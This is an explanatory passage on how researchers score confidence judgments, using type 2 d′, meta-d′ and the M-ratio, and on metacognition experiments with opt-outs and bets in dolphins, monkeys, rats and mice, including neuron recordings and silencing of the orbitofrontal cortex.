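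But students aren't ideal learners. A student who had forgotten some of her wins, or remembered her losses too vividly, would be less than 70% sure and would have a conscious reason to bet low. Wang and his colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what the students believed about the decks. They also found that a student's risk aversion in one task did not predict her risk aversion in the other, though it was fairly consistent between easy and hard versions of the same task. An experimenter therefore probably can't measure a person's risk aversion once and use it to correct all her bets.

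### Scoring bets fairly

Statistics can solve much of the remaining problem. A high bet counts as a type 2 hit after a correct answer and as a type 2 false alarm after a wrong one. The hit rate is the share of correct answers that received a high bet, which was 48% for GY. Betting high every time raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to 100%, so a fair score has to use both.

A natural way to combine the two rates is to apply the formula for d′, which converts both into standard-deviation units and subtracts one from the other. Fleming and Dolan used a score of this kind, known as type 2 d′, as did Dienes and Seth. But the formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, as Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*. The evidence behind correct and wrong answers doesn't have that shape, because the criterion for the original decision cuts each bell curve in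 two.

The three loss-averse observers in the table have identical evidence and use it perfectly, so a fair score would be the same for all of them. But their type 2 d′ rises as they become more cautious, from 0.61 to 0.67 to 0.74. This error can't explain the drop that Fleming and Dolan found with the faintest strings, because it would have raised the score as larger stakes made people more cautious.

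The type 2 curve avoids the assumption about bell curves. Suppose a volunteer rates her confidence from 1 to 4. The experimenter first counts only 4s as high confidence, then 3s and 4s, then 2s, 3s and 4s. Each way of counting gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which the experimenter plots as a point with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical axis. The curve runs through these points. All four rows of the table lie on the same curve, because becoming more or less cautious moves a person along her curve without changing its shape.

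The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is useless and 1 if it separates the two perfectly. For the observers in the table, it is about 0.67, the best anyone can do with a d′ of 1.05. If the stimuli become easier, d′ rises to 2 and the observers still judge themselves as well as possible, the area will be about 0.80, because stronger evidence makes their errors easier to recognise. An experimenter who uses this score to compare faint stimuli with bright ones will therefore find better self-judgment for the bright ones even when it is equally good for both.

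Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure called meta-d′ to remove this effect. The idea is to ask what d′ a perfect self-judge would need in order to produce the volunteer's confidence ratings. Suppose the volunteer has a d′ of 1.5, which makes her right about 77% of the time. If she judged her answers perfectly, the area under her type 2 curve would be about 0.73. Suppose it is only 0.67, the area that a perfect judge would have with a d′ of 1.05. Her meta-d′ is then 1.05, and her M-ratio is

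$$\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} = \frac{1.05}{1.5} = 0.7$$

In practice, a computer program fits meta-d′ to the full set of ratings instead of matching areas. High and low bets can also be enough to estimate meta-d′, because the ideal curves for different values of d′ never cross, so a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates lies on only one curve.

Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence judgment. They also point out that a person would get a low score without losing any evidence if their standard for "high" confidence changed from trial to trial. This might happen if someone bets boldly after a win and timidly after a loss. So a low M-ratio shows that confidence tracked accuracy less well than it could have, but it doesn't show why, let alone that the person was unaware of the stimulus.

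### How far the scores escape bias

Researchers adopted the M-ratio largely because they expected it to be independent of both task difficulty and readiness to report confidence. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested that expectation for 17 measures on six large existing datasets. From the hardest to the easiest condition, meta-d′ rose by about 2.5 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ to get the M-ratio therefore largely removes the influence of difficulty, though it overcorrects slightly.

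Rahnev tested the effect of readiness by recoding people's confidence ratings so that the same people appeared more or less confident. The M-ratio was about 0.27 standard deviations higher in the more confident version. This effect is small, but it means that in a betting experiment, a cautious bettor will look slightly worse at judging her answers than a bold one with the same knowledge. Rahnev suggests also calculating meta-noise, which estimates how much random error enters confidence after the decision. Meta-noise changes with readiness in the opposite direction, so a finding that holds up with both measures is unlikely to come from caution alone.

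*Measuring metacognitive performance*, which used simulations and real data, likewise found that the M-ratio still depends a little on task performance, and that the scores are unreliable with the number of trials experimenters usually collect. The volunteer with a d′ of 1.5, for example, makes about 23 errors in 100 trials. If she bets high on eight of them, her false-alarm rate is 35%, and two more such bets would raise it to 43%. Rahnev found that altering the confidence ratings on 2% of trials lowered average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98.

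In Rahnev's data, scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials agreed well if there were at least 100 trials in each set, but poorly if there were 50. Scores from different days agreed much less. The M-ratio's reliability from one day to another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.23 with 100 trials and only 0.42 with 400. These day-to-day figures come from a single group of 70 people, so they may not be typical. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions and ideally 400 for comparing people. *HMeta-d* describes a method that estimates efficiency for a whole group at once, which helps when each person completed few trials.

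The M-ratio is also less dependable when stimuli are faint, and these stimuli matter most in research on unconscious perception. If d′ is 0.3 and the estimate of meta-d′ is off by up to 0.15 in either direction, a participant who judges their own accuracy perfectly could get an M-ratio anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Rahnev therefore advises using tasks in which d′ is above 1 (about 69% correct). Many experiments on unconscious perception use harder stimuli than this.

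These scores also cannot show whether a person saw a particular stimulus. A single trial gives only one answer and one bet, so a lucky guess followed by a reckless bet looks the same as a correct answer the person was sure of. The M-ratio is calculated from the pattern across hundreds of trials, and very different experiences could produce the same pattern. For example, a person who saw the shape clearly on some trials and not at all on others could get the same score as someone who saw it dimly every time.

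## Monkeys and dolphins that decline trials or bet on their answers

A monkey can take thousands of trials to learn how a bet works, so researchers seeking type 2 judgments from animals started with a simpler method, letting the animals decline trials.

### The opt-out design

In the opt-out design, experimenters first train an animal to make an ordinary type 1 decision, such as touching one symbol if a box on a screen holds many dots and another if it holds few. The animal gets food for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, usually followed by a wait of several seconds. The experimenters then add a third response that lets the animal skip the trial for a modest but certain reward, such as a small snack or an easy trial. On some trials they leave the third response out, so the animal has to answer. These forced trials measure how accurate the animal is when it can't choose which trials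 to answer.

An animal that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should decline hard trials more often than easy ones. It should also be more accurate on the trials it chooses to take than on forced trials of the same difficulty.

Opting out more on hard trials is weak evidence by itself that an animal judges its own confidence, because it can learn that faint stimuli rarely lead to food. Higher accuracy on chosen tests can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a monkey sees the same faint stimulus 100 times. On 50 trials its nervous system picks up good evidence, and it would be right 90% of the time. On the other 50 the evidence is poor, and it would be right 60% of the time. Its accuracy on forced tests is therefore 75%. If it opts out whenever its evidence is poor, it will get 90% of its chosen tests right. A monkey that opts out because the stimulus looks faint can't tell the 100 identical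 stimuli apart, so it will decline at random and its accuracy will stay at 75%.

This works only if the experimenter compares tests of equal difficulty. If half the stimuli are easy to see (95% correct) and half are faint (55% correct), a monkey forced to take every test will again score 75%. A monkey that declines every test with a faint stimulus will score 95% on the rest without monitoring itself.

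How often an animal opts out also depends on the rewards. If a right answer brings R units of food and opting out brings r, a monkey that wants as much food as possible should opt out whenever its chance of being right is below r/R. If r is 80% of R, it should decline a test even when it is 75% sure of the answer. If opting out brings no food, it should always answer, unless it dislikes the waits after wrong answers enough to opt out anyway. So a monkey may opt out when it has a fairly good idea of the answer, or never opt out even though it knows it is guessing.

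*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) lists four generally accepted conditions for metacognition in animals, which the psychologist Robert Hampton set out in 2009. The animal must do something that experimenters can score for accuracy, and its accuracy must vary. It must also have a way to regulate that behaviour, such as skipping a test, and using it must improve the animal's results. All four conditions concern behaviour, so an animal could meet them by consulting its memory, reacting to its own hesitation, or using some feature of the display.

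### Tones and dots

The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published the first of these experiments in 1995. A bottlenose dolphin named Natua had to press one lever when he heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when he heard any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. A third lever replaced the trial with an easy one that earned him fish. Natua seldom pressed it when a tone was clearly low. He pressed it most for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which he could no longer tell apart from the 2,100-hertz tone. People who did a similar task opted out in nearly the same pattern.

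In Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming adds that the longer Natua wavered between the first two levers, the more likely he was to press the third. This could be a sign that he felt unsure. But Hampton classes hesitation as a public cue, which an observer could use to predict a mistake, rather than a private cue such as a memory. Natua might have learned that the third lever is the better choice after a lot of wavering.

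Smith's team interpreted the results fairly cautiously. They thought the dolphin's and the humans' responses were interesting analogues of each other and might depend on controlled decision processes. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, a 2007 article, goes further and cites pitch judgments of this kind as evidence that dolphins "demonstrate awareness of their own knowledge states". Natua's lever presses depended on how well he could tell the tones apart, but they don't show whether he was conscious of being unsure.

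In 1997, Smith's group gave two rhesus monkeys and a group of people the same joystick task. On each trial, they saw a box of lit pixels. A box with exactly 2,950 pixels counted as dense, and any box with fewer counted as sparse. Both monkeys and people opted out of answering most often when the box was just short of dense. Afterwards, the people said the display had prompted their "sparse" and "dense" answers, while feelings of doubt had prompted them to opt out.

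This is some evidence for premise 4, that what holds for people also holds for the animal. If people opt out because they feel unsure, and monkeys opt out on the same trials, perhaps monkeys feel unsure too. But the monkeys had far more rewarded practice than the people, so they had more opportunity to learn which boxes weren't worth answering. They could have treated "almost dense" as a third kind of box, with opting out as the right response to it.

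In another experiment that year, Wendy Shields, Smith and David Washburn made that strategy harder. They showed two boxes at once, and the monkeys had to judge whether both had the same density. The overall density changed from trial to trial, so the same box could appear in an easy trial or a hard one, and a monkey couldn't use one box alone to decide when to opt out. The monkeys still opted out most when the difference between the boxes was close to the smallest they could detect, and people again did much the same. However, the monkeys could still have learned that small differences led to fewer rewards.

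### Choosing whether to take a memory test

In these experiments, the animal opted out while it could still see the stimulus or had just heard it. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), Hampton removed the stimulus before the monkey chose. The monkey looked at a picture on a touchscreen, and the picture disappeared. After a delay, on two-thirds of trials, the monkey could touch one symbol to take a memory test or another to decline it. On the remaining third, it had to take the test.

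In the test, the monkey had to find the original picture among four. A correct choice earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining earned an ordinary food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts.

Hampton's two monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. They had to choose before the four pictures appeared, so they couldn't have declined because they found it hard to pick one. They declined more often when the trial began with no picture, which left them nothing to remember, and after longer delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten. One monkey behaved as Hampton predicted in every condition, and the other in all but one.

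A monkey could pass the trials without a picture by noticing the blank screen or the long wait. But if the delay is the same on every trial, nothing on the screen shows whether the monkey has forgotten the picture. The monkeys' higher accuracy on tests they chose to take is therefore better evidence that they were using the state of their own memory.

Subias and colleagues describe a later experiment that also made it harder for a monkey to use visible cues. The monkey continued to opt out appropriately when researchers disrupted its memory with magnetic pulses to the brain. Subias and colleagues also report that monkeys were less accurate when they had to decide before the test than when they could see the test pictures. One of the pictures may look familiar, and a monkey can use that familiarity without first checking what it remembers. Hampton's original test, in which monkeys decided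 before seeing the pictures, is therefore more demanding.

Hampton wrote that it is probably impossible to document the subjective, conscious properties of memory in animals that can't talk. He claimed to have found a functional parallel with conscious memory in humans, meaning that the monkeys could act on whether they had a memory, as people do when they report one.

Raj Persaud, a London psychiatrist (not the Navindra Persaud of the wagering experiments), made a bolder claim in his press account, writing that monkeys can assess some of their own knowledge "just like us". In the same article, Marc Hauser, an expert on animal intelligence, cautioned that it was hard to say how similar the monkeys' awareness of their memories was to ours. Hampton (2019) has since written that some metacognition in monkeys appears to rest on "introspection of private mental states". By "private" he means that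 only the animal has access to the information. He leaves open how closely such access matches the distinction between explicit and implicit cognition.

### Monkeys that bet

In 2005, Shields and colleagues had people and rhesus monkeys judge whether a display was sparse or dense, then bet on their answer before learning whether it was right. Larger bets brought bigger rewards for right answers and longer waits for wrong ones. Both species tended to bet more when they had answered correctly. Because the answer came first, the monkeys couldn't use the bet to avoid a difficult choice.

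*Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006; published in a journal in 2007) tested whether two rhesus monkeys that had learned to bet on their perceptual judgments could also bet on their answers in a memory task. The monkeys saw a series of pictures, then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether they were right, they chose between two icons. The high-risk icon earned them three tokens if they were right and lost them three if they were wrong, while the low-risk icon always earned them one. They could exchange tokens for food.

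The monkeys chose the high-risk bet more often after correct answers than after wrong ones from the start of the memory task, so they couldn't have relied on past rewards for particular pictures. They might still have relied on a cue that was also present in the earlier task, such as how quickly they had answered.

The payoffs also affect what a low bet means. If p is the chance of being right, the high-risk icon wins an average of

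$$3p - 3(1-p) = 6p - 3$$

tokens. That exceeds the certain token only if p is above two-thirds. With nine pictures to choose from, a pure guess is right 11% of the time. A monkey that is 60% sure therefore knows a great deal about the answer but should still bet low. With these payoffs, the above-chance accuracy on low bets that Dienes and Seth counted as unconscious knowledge could come from a monkey fully aware of how sure it was.

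In a second experiment, the monkeys had to touch pictures in a fixed order. They could find the order by trial and error or touch an icon for a hint, which highlighted the next picture. They got an M&M if they finished without hints and a banana pellet, which they liked less, if they used hints. The monkeys asked for fewer hints as they learned the order. Kornell and colleagues concluded that monkeys can monitor what they know, apply this ability to new tasks, and seek knowledge when they need it. Kornell considered consciousness separately in a 2009 review, *Metacognition in Humans and Animals*, and judged it "consistent with, but not required by" what animals had done.

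In an experiment that Subias and colleagues describe, the contrast of the pictures affected how confidently rhesus monkeys bet but not their accuracy. People have similar illusions about their own memory. If the monkeys had simply learned how often they were rewarded for each kind of picture, they should have bet the same on both kinds. Their bets seem to have depended partly on how easy the pictures were to see, which is usually a reasonable guide to accuracy but wasn't in this experiment.

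When researchers temporarily shut down particular regions of the frontal cortex, monkeys became worse at judging their memories but remembered just as well. In another study in the same review, monkeys used the speed of their answers as a guide to betting only when researchers had disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, which makes it less likely that healthy monkeys just bet low after slow answers. Both results support premise 2, since the monkeys seem to need an extra process to turn what they know into a sensible bet.

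### Neurons that predict an opt-out

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, looked for the internal estimate of confidence itself. Two rhesus monkeys watched moving dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. After a delay, they reported the direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had gone. Looking at it earned a guaranteed reward, about 80% as large as the reward for a correct answer. The monkeys didn't know while the dots were moving whether the third target would appear, so they had to judge the direction every time.

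Over 150,558 trials, the monkeys chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they declined it, they were more accurate than on trials where it wasn't offered, at almost every combination of motion strength and viewing time. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replayed exactly the same dots. The monkeys must therefore have relied at least partly on something inside them that varied from trial to trial, not just on how difficult the dots looked.

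The researchers recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex. Each neuron there fires faster as evidence builds up for an eye movement towards a particular part of the visual field. Its firing rate rose before the monkey chose the target in that part and fell before the monkey chose the opposite target. On trials where the monkey later took the sure target, the rate was between these two levels even before the sure target appeared.

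An in-between average could come from mixing trials with high firing rates and trials with low ones. Kiani and Shadlen rejected this explanation because the rates varied less from trial to trial than they would in a mixture. Even when the dots were identical, a monkey was more likely to opt out when a neuron's activity happened to be closer to the middle. Each neuron had only a small effect, as expected if the decision depends on many neurons.

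The researchers explained the behaviour with a model in which evidence about the direction accumulates until it reaches a limit or the dots stop. The probability of being right depends on how much evidence has accumulated and how long that took, and the monkey opts out when this probability is too low. They fitted the model's three parameters to the monkeys' accuracy on forced trials and how often they opted out. Without further adjustment, the model's predictions explained 95% of the variation in accuracy on trials where the monkeys declined the sure target.

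Kiani and Shadlen's finding is the best evidence from monkeys for premise 2, that the behaviour relies on an internal estimate of being right. Yet they thought it removed the need for metacognitive explanations, because the same accumulating evidence explained both the decision and the opt-out, and they called their own explanation "low-level". About awareness, they said only that if an animal is subjectively aware of how certain it is, it might base that awareness on signals like these.

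In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found similar information in monkeys that nobody had trained to bet or opt out. These monkeys looked at a target as soon as they had judged the direction. Just before they looked, neurons in the same area carried information about whether the choice was correct, and that information could produce the patterns of confidence seen in human behaviour. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that the monkeys use the information. Still, it means an animal might fail an opt-out test even though its brain contains the information needed to pass.

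### Species with weaker results

Pigeons have not reliably passed these tests. In 1999, Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth let pigeons choose whether to take a memory test before they saw it, as Hampton later did with monkeys. The pigeons were no more accurate on tests they chose than on forced ones. Shettleworth and Jennifer Sutton reported more negative results in 2008 in *Memory without awareness*. But these failures are a poor guide to whether pigeons are aware of anything, because a pigeon could have a vivid memory of a coloured light and never learn when it helps to press the key for declining the test.

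Capuchin monkeys are harder to classify. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment in which capuchins judged the density of pixels. The monkeys used a third response well when it meant "intermediate" and could earn food. They hardly used it when it let them decline the trial and earned nothing, even when wrong answers brought a penalty.

If the opt-out worked as just another name for medium stimuli, capuchins should have used it as readily as they used "intermediate". They didn't, which suggests that rhesus monkeys, which do use the opt-out in such tasks, aren't simply using it to label medium stimuli. Capuchins may still be able to tell when they are guessing. A guess between two answers is rewarded half the time, and capuchins tolerate risk well, so they may guess even when they are unsure. When researchers changed the rewards, capuchins did opt out more on trials they were likely to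 get wrong, though still not often.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by observing how the animal moves instead of letting it opt out. In one such test, capuchins answered a memory question on a computer, and any reward for a correct answer arrived in another room. Their movements before they learned the result suggested some confidence in correct answers, though less precisely than the movements of chimpanzees in an earlier, similar test. The chimpanzees lost the food if they didn't reach the dispenser in time.

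In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, capuchins could look before they chose a cup. They peeked more when they lacked information about where the food was or whether a cup would work, but they did not adjust where they looked to the information they were missing. The study suggests that capuchins may feel uncertain without knowing what they are uncertain about. Even that may overinterpret the results, since an animal that just looks around until it finds something useful would behave in much the same way.

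### Tests with less training and tighter controls

Most of the rhesus monkeys in these studies had years of computerised training, which gave them plenty of time to learn what earned rewards. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* reports a test in which each of 120 monkeys made only one decision. A person appeared to hide food in a set of tubes. Monkeys that saw where the food went tended to go straight there, while those whose view was blocked tended to go to a central spot from which they could check both hiding places. They can't have learned this from rewards during the experiment, although wild or free-ranging monkeys may have learned it from a lifetime of looking for food they can't see.

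A newer study, *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, addresses a different weakness of ordinary opt-out tasks. Hard trials also rarely earn a reward, so one can't tell whether the animal is judging its own ability or the odds of getting food. Four macaques judged the direction of moving dots. The proportion of dots moving together determined how likely the monkey was to answer correctly, while the number of dots determined how likely a correct answer was to earn a reward, regardless of the monkey's skill.

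The study reports that the macaques could estimate and compare both kinds of probability before they did the task, so they took account of how well they were likely to perform as well as the chance of reward set by the task. But the proportion of dots moving together is also visible, so a monkey could learn how often each proportion leads to a reward, just as it does for each number of dots. Kiani and Shadlen ruled out that kind of learning by replaying identical dots, which left no visible difference between the trials a monkey took and the ones it declined.

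## Rats and mice that decline trials or wait for a reward

In 2007, Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted Hampton's memory test for rats. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short (3.62 seconds or less) or long (4.42 seconds or more). Before classifying it, the rat could poke its nose into one of two lit openings. One opening brought out a lever for "short" and a lever for "long", and pressing the correct lever earned six food pellets. The other opening cancelled the test and earned three pellets. On forced trials, only the opening that led to the test lit up.

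Crystal (2019) reports in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* that rats declined more tests as the noises became harder to classify, and that their accuracy fell more steeply with difficulty when they could not decline. But these findings came from only three of the eight rats. The other five took 97.8% of the tests, and Foote and Crystal excluded them because they seemed not to have learned what the openings did.

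A critical blog post with the same title as the 2007 paper, *Metacognition in the Rat*, gives rough figures taken from the paper's graphs. The three rats declined about 0%, 40% and 20% of the easiest tests, and about 15%, 70% and 45% of the hardest. On the hardest tests, they were right about 75% of the time when they chose to take the test and just under 50% when they had no choice.

The post also points out a flaw in the rewards. Rats got three pellets for declining and six for a right answer, so a rat gains by declining only if its chance of being right is below 50%, and even a guess is right half the time. The five rats that almost never declined may therefore have learned the best strategy, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they could tell when they were guessing.

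The gap between 75% and 50% is also too big to come only from the rats declining tests they would have failed. One rat declined only 15% of the hardest tests. If it was right on 75% of the rest, its forced accuracy should have been at least 64%, even if it would have failed every test it declined. Something else must have lowered the forced scores, perhaps chance in a small sample or confusion when the second opening stayed dark.

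Foote and Crystal later tested eight more rats, which could replay the noise before answering. They wrote that their mixed results cast doubt on the earlier evidence for metacognition in rats. Crystal now argues that models without self-monitoring can reproduce the 2007 pattern.

### How confidence should change with difficulty

Adam Kepecs and his colleagues worked out how an ideal estimate of being right would behave, then looked for the same behaviour in rats. They define confidence as the probability that a choice is correct given the evidence for it. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs develop this definition formally in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*.

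Suppose a rat smells a mixture of two odours, A and B, and must go left if the mixture is more than half A. Its nervous system registers the percentage of A with some random error, whose standard deviation is σ. If every mixture was equally likely beforehand, the rat's chance of being right is

$$C = \Phi\left(\frac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

where D is the distance between the registered percentage and 50%, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its middle. With σ at 10 percentage points, a rat that registers 60% A should be 84% confident in going left. If it registers 52%, it should be 58% confident.

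This formula differs from the one for the square and the diamond because those shapes were always equally hard to tell apart. Here easy and hard mixtures come in random order, so the rat can't know how hard the next one will be.

An experimenter can't see D, but can work out how it should change on average. An easier mixture usually moves the evidence further onto the correct side, so confidence after correct choices should rise. An error happens only when noise carries the evidence across the boundary. With an easy mixture, this takes a lot of noise, and the even larger amount needed to carry the evidence far past the boundary is rarer still, so most errors fall just past it. If the evidence is on average half a standard deviation from the boundary, 51% of errors fall more than half a standard deviation past it, compared with 27% if the average is two standard deviations away.

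The formula gives these average levels of confidence:

| Average distance from the boundary, in units of σ | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 79% | 71% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 68% |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 64% |

So as the stimuli get easier, confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the folded-X pattern. In the first row, an ideal observer is 75% confident about choices that are right half the time, because it doesn't know that the mixture is exactly even. Noise usually makes the mixture seem to lean one way, and across the whole range of mixtures, choices based on evidence that leans that far are right about 75% of the time.

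The fall in confidence on errors is useful evidence because a rat that had learned only how often each mixture led to a reward would be more confident about easy mixtures whether or not it had chosen correctly. However, Insabato, Pannunzi and Deco (2016), in *Neural correlates of metacognition*, argue that a simple mechanism for estimating difficulty can produce the same pattern.

### Odour mixtures and orbitofrontal neurons

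Kepecs, Naoshige Uchida, Hatim Zariwala and Zachary Mainen looked for this pattern in a 2008 study. Their rats sniffed odour mixtures and went left or right for water. While the rats waited to find out whether they had chosen correctly, the researchers recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps predict rewards. Many of these neurons fired much as the model of confidence predicted.

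*Choice difficulty and confidence in the brain* describes some neurons in rats that fired more when confidence should have been low. After errors, their firing increased as the mixtures became easier. In one version of the task, the rats could give up on a trial and start another, and after errors they likewise gave up more often when the mixture had been easy.

A neuron that tracked only the average reward for each mixture would fire equally after right and wrong choices about that mixture, so the recordings are evidence for premise 2, that the behaviour relies on an internal estimate of being right. In later recordings, single orbitofrontal neurons carried a confidence signal whether the rat had judged a smell or a sound, which makes it less likely that they were responding to some peculiarity of the odours. The neurons' activity also predicted how long the rat would wait for a reward and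 how it would adjust its later choices.

In a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2008), Kepecs called confidence estimation a core part of decision-making, "probably found throughout the animal kingdom". He and his colleagues noted that others had thought such estimates required conscious awareness, but that their model computed them with fairly simple operations.

A year earlier, Koch and Preuschoff had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from betting. The rats' neurons are evidence that rats are aware if estimating confidence requires awareness, but if rats can estimate confidence by simple means, their success is a reason to doubt that it does. The recordings fit either argument. Choosing between them would require independent evidence of whether the rats were aware of the odours, which the recordings don't provide.

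### Betting with time

The 2008 study also found that rats waited longer for a delayed reward when they should have been more confident. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, had rats bet on each choice with the time they were willing to wait. Ten rats sniffed mixtures of two odours, chose the left or right port, and had to keep their snouts there until water came. After a correct choice, the water arrived at a random time between 0.5 and 8 seconds, usually early in that range. After a wrong choice, no water came and no signal marked the error, so the rat eventually left to start a new trial.

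On correct trials, the rats normally waited only until the water arrived, so the experimenters withheld it on 10% to 15% of those trials to see how long the rats would stay.

How long should a rat wait? When it reaches the port, the chance that water is coming equals its confidence, C. This chance falls as time passes, because water would probably have arrived by now if the choice had been right. Meanwhile, the rat is losing time that it could spend on new trials. It should leave when the rate at which it can expect water from staying drops below κ, the average rate at which it earns water over the session. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with time constant τ, the best waiting time is

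$$\tau\left[\ln\frac{C}{1-C} + \ln\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right]$$

or zero if this is negative. In the experiment, τ was 1.5 seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that κτ is 0.2, which means that the rat should leave once its chance of having been right has dropped to 20%. A rat that was 60% sure at the start should then wait 2.7 seconds. At 80% it should wait 4.2 seconds, and at 95%, 6.5 seconds. The first term in the brackets is the logarithm of the odds of being right, which Peirce and Jastrow had proposed as the basis of their own confidence ratings.

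The second term represents the rat's impatience. If new trials become more rewarding and κτ rises to 0.3, all three waits shorten by 0.8 seconds, but their order stays the same. An experimenter can therefore learn which choices the rat was surer of without knowing how much it values its time.

An opt-out shows only whether confidence was above or below a single cut-off, and rewards like Foote and Crystal's can set that cut-off at an almost useless level. A declined trial also leaves the experimenter with no answer to score. Lak and colleagues point out that an animal might decline because it is inattentive or unmotivated, without judging any particular decision. When a rat waits for a reward, the experimenter gets both a choice and a graded bet on the same trial. Waiting times also give many points on the type 2 curve, while a single yes-or-no bet gives one.

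How long a rat waits also depends on its sense of time, which becomes less precise over longer intervals. Seven of the ten rats tended to wait longer if they had been right on the previous trial, although the effect was small and wasn't significant across the group. A rat might do this because it had just learned to expect more water.

To test their model, Lak and colleagues estimated each rat's σ from its choices and adjusted κ to fit the overall spread of its waiting times, after allowing for imprecise timing. The model closely predicted the relation between waiting and accuracy, although they hadn't fitted it to that relation. For moderately difficult mixtures, all ten rats were more accurate on trials with long waits than on trials with short ones. Across all mixtures, accuracy rose from chance on trials with the shortest waits to nearly perfect on those with the longest. Waiting times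 also showed the folded X, lengthening after correct choices and shortening after errors as the mixtures became easier.

The first of these results matters most for premise 2, because learning to wait longer for certain mixtures can't explain it. Something that varied inside the animal must have affected both its accuracy and its bet, as when Kiani and Shadlen replayed dots to their monkeys.

### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

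Recordings can't show whether a rat uses a signal, so Lak and colleagues temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex with the drug muscimol. They implanted tubes in nine rats to deliver it, but later found that only four had all their tubes in the right place. The main results come from these four.

With the region silenced, the rats chose between the odours as accurately as before, and their average wait was about the same. But their waits depended much less on whether they were right. They waited less than before after correct choices and longer than before after errors. The area under the type 2 curve also fell. That area usually changes with accuracy, but accuracy hadn't changed, so the drop reflects a poorer match between waiting and being right.

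The unchanged average wait makes some simpler explanations unlikely. If the drug had reduced the rats' interest in water, they should have left earlier on every trial, and if it had sped up or slowed their sense of time, all their waits should have shifted in one direction. In two of the five excluded rats, some of the drug reached a nearby region that processes smells, and their choices became less accurate. In the other three, the tubes lay too far to the side, and neither their choices nor their waits changed.

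Like GY with faint stimuli, the four rats made good decisions but bet poorly on them. By Persaud and his colleagues' reasoning, silencing the region would have made the rats unaware of being right. But Lak and colleagues think it likely that the brain computes confidence together with the choice, in regions that handle perception, and then passes it to the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, the drug may have left the estimate intact and prevented the rats from using it to decide how long to wait. A subject's bad bets may likewise come from a failure anywhere between its estimate and its action.

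More recent work suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex is involved in more than confidence in a decision already made. Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, had mice listen for a change in a sound. Between blocks of trials, the researchers changed how reliably the sounds predicted a reward but kept the sounds the same. Mice responded later when the sounds were less reliable, and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex weakened this adjustment. In the researchers' model, silencing also increased lapse-like responses.

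These mice waited *before* responding, so they waited longer when the evidence was less reliable, whereas Lak's rats waited longer when they had more reason to trust their choice. The mice could also adjust their timing to a whole block without judging whether any one response was right, so their timing isn't a type 2 judgment. But the lapses suggest that the region can affect a decision while it is being made, an effect Lak and colleagues didn't see in their well-trained rats.

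AZoLifeSciences' *Rat Study Reveals Orbitofrontal Cortex Cells That Power Learning Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a finding from the University of California, Los Angeles, that some neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex are most active when the outcome of a decision is uncertain. This suggests that they help the animal learn. Uncertainty about outcomes is broader than doubt about one's own perception. If a lever gives a reward at random half the time, a rat can see the lever perfectly and still not know what will happen when it presses.

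### Confident false alarms in mice

In 2021, Katharina Schmack and colleagues used waiting time to study something closer to experience. Mice listened for a tone in background noise, went to one port for "tone" or another for "no tone", and then waited for a reward. Sometimes a mouse chose "tone" when none had played and waited a long time. The researchers called this a hallucination-like perception, which Schmack defines in *Antibody-mediated autoimmunity in symptom-based disorders* as a false perception expressed with high certainty.

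Ketamine, which can cause psychosis-like experiences in people, made these confident false alarms more common. The false alarms were associated with activity in circuits that carry dopamine from the midbrain to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks dopamine receptors, eliminated them. Schmack and colleagues also gave people a similar task, and those who more often made confident false alarms also reported more hallucinations.

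Even a mouse with normal hearing would make a few confident false alarms. Suppose the evidence from background noise alone averages one standard deviation below the boundary for reporting a tone. The mouse will then report a tone on 16% of the trials without one. On about one in seven of those false alarms, the evidence will be more than one standard deviation above the boundary, enough for a fairly confident answer. So the effects of the drugs are more informative than the existence of confident false alarms.

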